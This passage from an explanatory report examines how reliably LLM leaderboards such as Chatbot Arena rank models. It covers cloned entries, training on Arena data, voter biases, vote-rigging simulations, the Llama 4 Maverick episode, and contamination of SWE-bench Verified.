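Here n is the number of test questions, k is the number of submissions and M is the number of accounts the participant controls. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, submitting ten times as often makes little difference. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of questions needed from about 1,000 to about a million. Using ten accounts multiplies the number needed by ten, and a participant who opens a new account for every submission defeats the Ladder completely.

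Private testing on Arena is more like this last case. Each variant has its own label, and the provider sees each variant's score, however it compares with the previous one. But Arena has a protection that fixed tests lack, because its users keep writing new prompts and there is no list of answers to extract. A provider can learn what voters tend to like, but not how they will cast each future vote.

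*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the older problem to benchmarks with several criteria, where users can ask for a ranking under weights they choose. It keeps Blum and Hardt's modest goal of reporting an accurate value only for the best model submitted so far.

### Entering copies in public

A provider can benefit from luck without private tests by releasing several near-identical models and letting them all compete, since customers and reporters will notice the highest-ranked one. Hays and colleagues analyse this strategy, which they call cloning. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

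They prove that Arena's ranking method rewards a provider for submitting an extra copy of a model under fairly general conditions. The model must have some chance of leading a ranking that the provider cares about, the provider must not already be sure of winning it, and there must be enough models and votes. The last condition is needed because a copy also changes which opponents other models face, which can hurt the provider. With enough models and votes, this effect becomes small compared with the extra chance of winning, even though more votes reduce luck.

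To estimate how much a provider could gain by entering copies of a model, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. In these simulations, some models rose by seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and for models whose scores were close to those of several others. Hays and colleagues found no provider entering copies deliberately.

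Their remedy is to have each provider rank its own models in advance, and to prevent any model from scoring higher than one its provider ranked above it. Suppose a provider enters copies A and B and ranks A first. If the votes give A 1480 and B 1490, B drops to 1480. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the provider's best score is whatever A received, as if B had never entered. Arena wouldn't have to identify copies, which would be difficult when it can't inspect the models.

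The method has a drawback for honest providers. A company with a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might care most about leading the open-weight ranking. If it ranked the proprietary model first and that model had an unlucky run of votes, the open-weight model's score would fall too. The company might therefore rank the open-weight model first to protect its score. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the method separately within each ranking, or only to models whose confidence intervals overlap.

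Even a perfect version would remove only the effect of luck, because their analysis assumes that enough votes reveal a model's true quality. A variant that merely suits Arena's voters would still count as better.

Extra entries might also help a provider by changing the order of the other models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model shares a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting method in which adding a candidate can change how the others rank. Tests on Arena data found the rankings vulnerable to this tactic, called strategic nomination. The dataset was smaller than Arena's full leaderboard, where changing a model's rank would probably take more entries.

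### Training on Arena's data

A provider choosing between finished variants uses only their scores, but it could also use the prompts and votes to make new variants that score higher. Arena's prompts have peculiarities worth learning. They cannot be longer than 12,000 characters, and many come from software developers, who like puzzles and mathematics. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

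Singh and colleagues tested the benefit of training on Arena data by fine-tuning, or further training, three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena had selected from its users' questions. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice test, to see whether any improvement carried over.

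| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the improvement on ArenaHard came with the first 30%. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 112%, is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, and it is large partly because the starting win rate was low. The increase of 26 percentage points took the model from clearly worse than Llama to about equal.

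LMArena replied that the experiment is not evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The number of prompts is not a serious problem for the main result, because each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points and the gain from the first 30% of Arena data was 19 points. The gain of 7 points from 30% to 70% is less certain, especially as the researchers trained only one model for each mixture.

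A better objection is that ArenaHard's judge is GPT-4o rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee a similar match for a model trained on Arena data, which might learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. By Arena's formula, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points, close to the gap between first place and a small IBM model in November 2026. It would be surprising if a few days of fine-tuning could produce that gain with human voters, so the ArenaHard result should not be converted into Arena points.

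The MMLU results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific and do not generalize. But the version trained on the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and the middle version lost more. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and a model can get much better at answering open-ended questions without learning new facts. A fairer comparison would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena, with human judges.

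Part of the gain may also be unrelated to preferences particular to Arena. Battle records contain answers as well as prompts, and some answers come from models much stronger than the one in the experiment. Imitating those answers could improve a small model in general. To separate this effect from adaptation to Arena, the researchers could have trained a fourth version on equally good answers to prompts from another source.

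On the other hand, the experiment may understate what a large provider can achieve. Singh and colleagues didn't tune the training process, and they estimate that some companies could have five to ten times as much Arena data. Providers could also use the data without training on it directly, for example by studying the mix of topics and collecting or generating similar examples.

Training on the test is an old worry for fixed benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proposes measuring how exposed a multi-task benchmark is by calculating the smallest share of its tasks that a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. Arena has no such list of tasks, so a provider can only train for typical prompts and preferences, which is harder to detect and to distinguish from making a better product. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) treats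 this as a contest in which companies divide their investment between different qualities according to what the leaderboard rewards, and studies how this affects the diversity of models.

The most direct way to test whether Arena data raises a model's score with human voters would be to enter the three fine-tuned models on Arena. With 3,000 votes each, a difference of 20 points between two of them would be visible. Singh and colleagues did not report such a test, so the size of the effect, if any, is unknown.

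## Studies of what crowd votes reward and how few votes change a ranking

More votes make a crowd-voted ranking more precise, but not more valid if the voters share a taste that has little to do with the quality the ranking is meant to measure.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer answers, which 55% of voters prefer. That model would score about 35 points higher on the Arena scale, however many people vote.

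| Votes between the two models | Measured gap, with its 95% margin | Does the range include the true gap of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 ±68 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 35 ±22 | No |
| 100,000 | 35 ±2 | No |

The margin of error with 100 votes is wide enough to include the right answer. Collecting 100,000 votes narrows the margin but leaves the 35-point error, so the right answer falls outside it.

Careless voting distorts a ranking less than a bias that voters share. If a fifth of voters click at random and the rest prefer the better model 60% of the time, that model still wins 58% of its battles. Its lead shrinks, but with enough votes it still ranks higher. To show that Arena's ranking is invalid, critics therefore need evidence that voters share a bias, not just that they vote hastily.

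### How often crowd votes match expert judgments

Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge battles that Arena's users had already voted on. Crowd voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to crowd voters overlooking factual errors.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly selected judges give the same verdict on a random question. Without ties, two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 72% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

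If every battle has a right answer and everyone makes mistakes independently, a rough estimate from the middle of each range is that an expert would be right about 92% of the time and a crowd voter about 83%. The crowd voter would therefore make about twice as many mistakes. The real error rates are probably lower, because some battles are a matter of taste and have no right answer. Thousands of votes would average out random voting mistakes, but not those caused by overlooking factual errors, because these always help the model that made the error.

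The test was also fairly easy. It matched GPT-4 Turbo with two clearly weaker models, and judges agree more easily when one answer is obviously better. The leading models of late 2026 are much closer in quality.

A far harsher figure comes from Surge AI, which looked at 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid volunteers do the job badly. It gives two examples. In one, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. (The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.)

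Surge does not disclose how it selected the 500 votes, who regraded them, what criteria they used or how it counted ties. Two careful people could easily differ over whether a battle was a tie or a narrow win. If Surge counted those cases as disagreements, a 52% disagreement rate might not be alarming. If it left out ties, 52% would mean that the crowd did no better than a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Chiang and colleagues. Sampling error in 500 votes is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the gap between the two results must come from the choice of battles, the graders or the scoring.

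Surge also asserts that voters skim answers for two seconds, without giving timing data. Its two examples show the same kind of mistake that Chiang and colleagues reported, but they are too few to show how common it is.

### Length, formatting and style control

Surge says the easiest ways to climb Arena's ranking are to write longer answers and add bold headings, bullet points and emojis, but it publishes no measurements of these effects. Arena's operators also found that length and formatting affect votes, and they introduced style control to adjust for both.

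Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − …)/400))

Each x measures a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is or how many more headings it has. Each b is how many points that difference is worth to the average voter. The fitting procedure estimates the b's and the models' scores together from the same votes.

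Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of battles when its answer is twice as long, but in only 50% when the answers are equally long. If the two kinds of battle are equally common, A wins 57% overall and a plain ranking puts it 49 points ahead. Style control attributes this whole advantage to length. It estimates that doubling an answer's length adds 100 points, and it gives the two models equal scores.

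When LMSYS introduced the adjustment in August 2024, it found that length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold text. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. An answer may be longer because it covers a case that the shorter one leaves out. The regression uses the length of an answer but not the reason for it, so it counts part of a real advantage as style. To separate the two, Arena would need an experiment in which voters compared versions of the same answer that differed only in length or layout.

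Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. A flattering tone or a confident false claim can still win votes, and the adjustment does not make voters check facts. The adjusted score estimates which model voters would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length and layout. That may be useful to a developer comparing models' content, but a customer will receive answers in whatever length and layout the model produces.

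### Who votes and what they ask

By January 2024, Arena had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The average prompt was about 95 tokens (roughly 70 words), and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Most votes therefore rewarded a good first answer to a short request, and they are weak evidence of how a model performs in a long project.

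Answers to some of the questions can be judged only by taste. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena's most common topics include poetry writing and movie recommendations. Preferences about poems are worth knowing, but they may not help much in choosing between two strong models for other work.

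Chen and colleagues also describe the voters as a large and changing public, and a different public can produce a different ranking even if everyone votes honestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Eve Fleisig and colleagues took about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and simulated a surge of up to 10,000 extra battles in one language. Extra Hungarian battles moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, and extra Croatian battles moved Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd.

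These examples probably overstate the effect. Fleisig and colleagues picked the language in which each model ranked highest, and a language needed only 20 real battles to qualify. Copying such a small sample thousands of times also copies its random error. But the audience can change substantially, as the growth of Russian on Arena showed.

### When one ranking fails a divided public

Even a perfectly representative sample of voters may not share a single order of preference. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary publics. In the polarized public, 60% of people rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed public, ten equal groups each have a different order. In both publics, the model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the battles in every pair. Because these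 win rates are identical, the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking for both publics, with model a first and model f last.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed public, everyone's favourite is among a, b and c, but in the polarized public, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to detect this. A set W of k models is locally stable if, for every model m outside it,

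share of users who prefer m to every model in W ≤ 1/k

A ranking is stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k. In the polarized public, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. That exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is not stable. Moving f into the top three would fix it.

Their method for building a stable list works in rounds:

1. Ask a sample of users to compare models, and fill about half of the places with a group that serves many of them well.
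2. Set aside the users who now have a model they like.
3. Fill about half of the remaining places for the users who are left, and repeat until the list is full.

To turn such lists into a ranking, they build one list of each size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and order the models by the first list that includes each one. A simpler version adds one model at a time.

Arena could not apply this method to its existing votes. The method has to choose each user's next pair of models based on earlier answers. It also needs more comparisons from each user as the list gets longer, but early Arena users cast fewer than three votes on average.

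Haghtalab and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated voters. They took the 20 highest-ranked models from a release of about 140,000 Arena votes and created a faction for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. Each faction's members had preferences that varied around the model ranking for that category. When preferences within factions were tightly clustered, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and the top five. When they were more spread out, it failed only for the top five, and when they were very spread out, it passed in every case. Both versions of the new method passed every test.

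The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the ranking built from lists of doubling size, it allows at least 64/k of users to prefer an excluded model. For a top 20, that exceeds 100%, so the guarantee sets no limit. Real people also do not belong to one category of prompt, since the same person may want both code and poems. The simulation shows that Arena's method can shut out a faction, but not that it has done so.

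A stable ranking also has a drawback. In the polarized public, it would place f above d even though 60% of people prefer d, so readers could no longer assume that a higher-ranked model wins more battles. Separate boards for coding, search and other uses avoid this problem for people who know what they need. They help less when people disagree about something no board covers, such as whether answers should be warm or brief.

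### How few votes separate the leading models

Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. Huang, Shen and colleagues found the two votes by estimating how much each vote contributed to the gap between a pair of models. They then deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking to check the result. In the two deleted votes, the second-placed model had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

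Upsets have extra influence because a vote affects a model's score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss has 1.8 times the effect of a loss in an even battle. Even so, a single vote changes a well-tested model's score very little. Deleting such an upset would raise the score of a model with 5,000 votes by roughly 0.16 points, so the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo must have been almost exactly tied.

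In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the same arithmetic, that lead would have disappeared if about 43 of Carbon's 4,255 votes had gone the other way.

Huang, Shen and colleagues ran the same check on other Arena leaderboards, two sports, and MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to test language models.

| Data | Votes or games | Number removed to change the leader | Share |
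|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

They suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because it used carefully written questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. But it also compared only six models, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so the gaps between them were probably wider. The basketball results involved no voters, yet they were more fragile than three of the four Arena boards. This kind of fragility is mainly a sign of a close race, not a measure of how good the judges were.

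Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried adding votes and reversing them. On an Arena dataset of the same size, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine changed the leader. (Their search needed more removals than the two that Huang, Shen and colleagues found, so neither method necessarily finds the smallest number.)

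They then set a harder test, in which the lower model had to overtake its rival by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for example, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. Because 19 votes is still a tiny share of the data, confidence intervals only reduce the fragility.

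These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the votes that would change the ranking most. Changing 30 votes at random barely changed the order. Even reversing the 30 most influential votes swapped only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. A ranking can therefore reliably show which models are broadly strong even when the exact order of neighbouring models depends on a few people's votes.

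Removing a whole model had wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and its votes, 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Fleisig and colleagues found smaller effects in their own data, where including or excluding a family of models moved others by up to four places. Both results support Singh and colleagues' concern that which models Arena includes affects how the others rank. But Arena keeps the past votes of models it retires, so retiring a model is less drastic than deleting it with its votes.

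### Simulations of vote manipulation

Rankings are also easier to manipulate when models' scores are close. Providers gain from a higher rank, and people who bet on which model will lead Arena could gain from changing the result. To cheat, voters would first have to recognize the anonymous models, which several teams have found to be possible.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added rigged votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past Arena votes on 129 models. Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places in a run that added about 27,000 votes, while the same number of ordinary votes moved it by one place. Hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank, but larger rises took thousands. With 20,000 votes, the average rise was about ten places.

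Most of the targets were small, older models, which started at about 92nd place on average. Scores are often close in the lower half of a long table, so a few points can move a model many places. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker sometimes misidentified the models, the two strategies raised targets by an average of five and three places.

Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which simulated attempts to manipulate the top of the leaderboard. Moving one of the top five models up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, but the attacker would have had to start about 206,000 battles to cast them, because any one model appears only occasionally. That much activity would give the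 site's operators many chances to detect the attack.

Arena has grown since then, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed to change a ranking rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The text board now has more than five times as many votes as the copies in these simulations, but also more than three times as many models as the copy Min and colleagues used. The average model therefore has only about 1.6 times as many votes, and a new model may have a few thousand. Arena's smaller boards are easier to influence than the text board.

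In early 2025, Arena already used bot detection, limits on each user's activity, and checks for unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had described one such check, which compares a new user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Arena was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs. None of the studies measured how well the complete set of defences works on the live site.

Stronger defences can also make the ranking worse. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes against heavy favourites, which reduced attackers' average gain from about ten places to six or seven. But a model that honestly wins 75% of its battles against a rival loses the other 25%, and discarding those losses would make it look stronger than it is. Nasr and his co-authors proposed adding random noise to the published scores, so that an attacker who copied the public ranking to look normal would stand out.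 More noise catches more attackers but makes the published table less accurate. Nasr's team also accepts that a login requirement may change how people use the site, and that no defence would stop someone who could hire enough real people.

Style control does not protect the ranking either. Min and colleagues repeated their smaller simulation on a version of the ranking that adjusted for length. Vicuna-7B, an old model, rose 6 to 13 places, compared with 4 to 9 on the ordinary ranking.

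Fleisig and colleagues tested a way of counting votes that gives less weight to wins by weak models, to counter providers who add extra models to change the order of the others. The largest gain from this tactic fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They took the idea from national elections in the Pacific. Kiribati has used the Borda count, which can be manipulated in the same way, and researchers have documented effective manipulation there. Politicians in Nauru tried the same tactics with much less success under a rule that gives less weight to low preferences.

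None of these studies documents a real case of manipulation on Arena. They all used copies of past votes, not the live ranking. Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because Min and colleagues found that some of their simulated attacks were hard to distinguish from normal voting.

### Rank intervals as a way to report ties

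A numbered list puts models in order even where the votes show a tie. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each model a range of ranks instead. Arena's rank spread is a similar range, but Arena checks whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, while Neuhof and Benjamini test whether each pair of models differs by more than chance would explain.

Each of the 45 models is compared with 44 others. If none of them really differed, 44 tests at the usual 5% standard would still produce about two false differences. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's procedure to correct for this. The clearest difference has to meet a standard 44 times stricter than usual, the next clearest a standard 43 times stricter, and so on until one fails.

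They applied the method to 45 models from Arena's release of about 140,000 votes in mid-2025 and compared the results with Arena's own rank spread.

| Model | Plain rank | Arena's rank spread | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental version | 7 | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 10–19 | 9–20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 14–24 | 11–24 |
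| Llama 4 Maverick, downloadable version | 38 | 35–40 | 35–40 |

First place was secure, but the model listed second could have ranked anywhere from second to seventh. For about half of the models, the new intervals were identical to Arena's, and most of the others were slightly wider. The two methods agree so often because Arena's rule is already strict, since two confidence intervals stop overlapping only at a bigger gap than an ordinary test would require.

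The choice of method matters more when models are truly tied. In simulations with ties, Neuhof and Benjamini also tried the bootstrap, a common technique that recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the data. Its ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own method. Their guarantee applies to a model chosen in advance, not to whichever model finishes first, so the interval for a model that leads by luck can still be misleading.

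Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a wider range, for a model's rank on an untested task. They used 15 models and treated the 57 subjects of MMLU as separate tasks. In abstract algebra, the differences between the models were too small to detect, while in high-school macroeconomics the models fell into clear groups. More questions would make the ranks within each subject more certain, but the range for a new subject would stay wide because a model is not equally good at every subject. Neuhof and Benjamini did not calculate such ranges for Arena, because its prompt categories overlap.

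Neither kind of range can correct for a taste that voters share. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick in the table are 130 points and 31 places apart, and their intervals are far from overlapping. Voters clearly preferred the experimental version, but these numbers cannot show whether it was more capable.

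## Cases in which a high rank and a model's quality diverged

The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick scored so differently because Meta had tuned one for conversation and released the other. Maverick's launch is the best-known case of an Arena rank that misled people. Two other popular rankings, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, had validity problems for different reasons. What happened to these two and Arena afterwards is a rough test of whether a ranking loses authority when its validity fails.

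### How an experimental model took second place

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited an Arena score of 1417. That score put Maverick second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Arena had ranked more than 400 models by then.

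The sentence reporting the score attributed it to an "experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found that Meta's documents elsewhere described this version as "optimized for conversationality". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta had therefore disclosed the difference from the start, but even careful readers missed it. Willison told The Verge that the second-place ranking had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He now considered the score worthless, adding, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

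Arena responded within about three days. It complained that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the released version. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. By 12 April, the released Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard.

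### How misleading the rank was

The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models in that part of the table had similar scores. The 130-point gap in the mid-2025 vote data is a better guide to that difference. By Arena's formula, a gap of that size means the experimental version would win about 68% of battles against the released one.

Length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, still far above where the released version would appear. Voters may have liked its tone or emojis, which the 2024 adjustment did not cover, or its answers may have been better in other ways. Arena was working on an adjustment for sentiment at the time, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

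The released model's low rank was also an imperfect measure of its quality. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, close to GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder also noted that Arena ranked Qwen 2.5, an older model, above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But scores on fixed tests can depend on which answer formats are accepted. When Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 although the model had not changed.

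Maverick's weakness was much larger on long documents. On a reading test by the website Fiction.live, with stories of 120,000 tokens (roughly 90,000 words), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly and Maverick 28.1%. The experimental version of Maverick had ranked second on Arena, one place below Gemini. Arena's ranking was based mostly on short prompts, so it could hardly have revealed this difference. Even if Meta had released the experimental version, its rank would have been a poor guide for someone who wanted to analyse long reports.

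### Meta's denials and a later admission

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that the special version was optimized for chat and also did well on Arena. Meta denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called that "simply not true" and blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

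In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that LeCun was leaving to found his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta and perhaps some reason to criticize it.

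His account covers more than Meta's original disclosure, which concerned only the Arena score. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on the benchmark questions, because choosing a different model for each benchmark is a separate practice. It doesn't show how much of the Arena score came from choosing the best of Meta's 27 private variants and how much came from tuning for conversation.

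### Arena's rules before and after

The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena was also partly responsible, since it had helped Meta with pre-release testing and its own label for the model ended in "Experimental". Willison called LMArena's statement a "pseudo-apology". A few weeks later, in its reply to the audit by Singh and colleagues, LMArena said it had only ever published results for publicly available models. But Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for a model that nobody could download, which is hard to reconcile with LMArena's claim.

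Arena had promised to update its policies, but it took longer to close this gap. Its mid-2025 policy required listed models to be publicly available and to stay on Arena's site for at least two weeks. It did not yet include the current rule that a model launched early must match its public release. By April 2026, Arena had added that rule and raised the minimum period of access to 30 days.

This rule would have covered Maverick, but enforcing it is harder for proprietary models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare its answers with those on Arena. When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders see only the answers, and small differences from the Arena version are easy to miss.

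### The closing of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Three weeks before Maverick's launch, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped taking submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard, which was still popular. The leaderboard ran the same tests on open models from anyone, including hobbyists. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, counts more than 11,000 models since 2023. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that about two million people visited the leaderboard in the year before a 2024 overhaul.

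That overhaul replaced all the tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that some models' training data had included questions from two of the old tests, GSM8K, which covers mathematics, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. MMLU, another old test, contained wrong answers. GSM8K's scoring also treated a colon as the end of an answer, so a model that began "Here is the solution:" could lose credit because its solution came after the colon. This rule hurt wordy models, whereas long answers tended to help on Arena.

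The new version used six harder tests and ranked 4,576 models before it closed on 13 March 2025. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because the tests didn't measure models' growing ability to reason and to act as agents. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes retiring benchmarks for reasons that include obsolescence, saturation and a high error rate. The scores could still be accurate for the six tests, but they had become weaker evidence that a model near the top was among the best.

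Hugging Face retired its leaderboard before any comparable scandal. A user named burtenshaw announced the retirement on 14 March in a post on Hugging Face's site and recommended several alternatives, with Arena as the "first port of call" for finding the best model. One person replied that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their own models with the rest. That person had wanted Hugging Face to change the tests every few months and keep the leaderboard open.

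The old results stayed in use after the leaderboard closed. In July 2025 it still had about 13,300 likes, more than any other application on Hugging Face's site, but people rarely withdraw a like, so the total is little evidence that anyone still relied on it. Research papers are better evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined whether tests give credit for admitting ignorance and found that most did not. It included the leaderboard's scoring because the leaderboard had been so influential, even though it was no longer updated. A closed leaderboard can therefore continue to shape research as an object of study or a source of data, even though it can't help anyone choose among new models.

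### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether its changes solve the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500.

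SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in the launches of leading models. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that OpenAI also used it to assess safety, because the ability to do software work independently was one of the things that could move a model into a higher risk category.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced on 23 February that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

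| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept only one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The fix had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description |
| Tests require work that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found difficult, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

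A higher score could mean that a model remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They were worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes. Some of the other solutions could have been good guesses, so memory may not account for all 6.2 points.

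OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave one problem's description and fix when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it, so we can't use it to correct their ranking.

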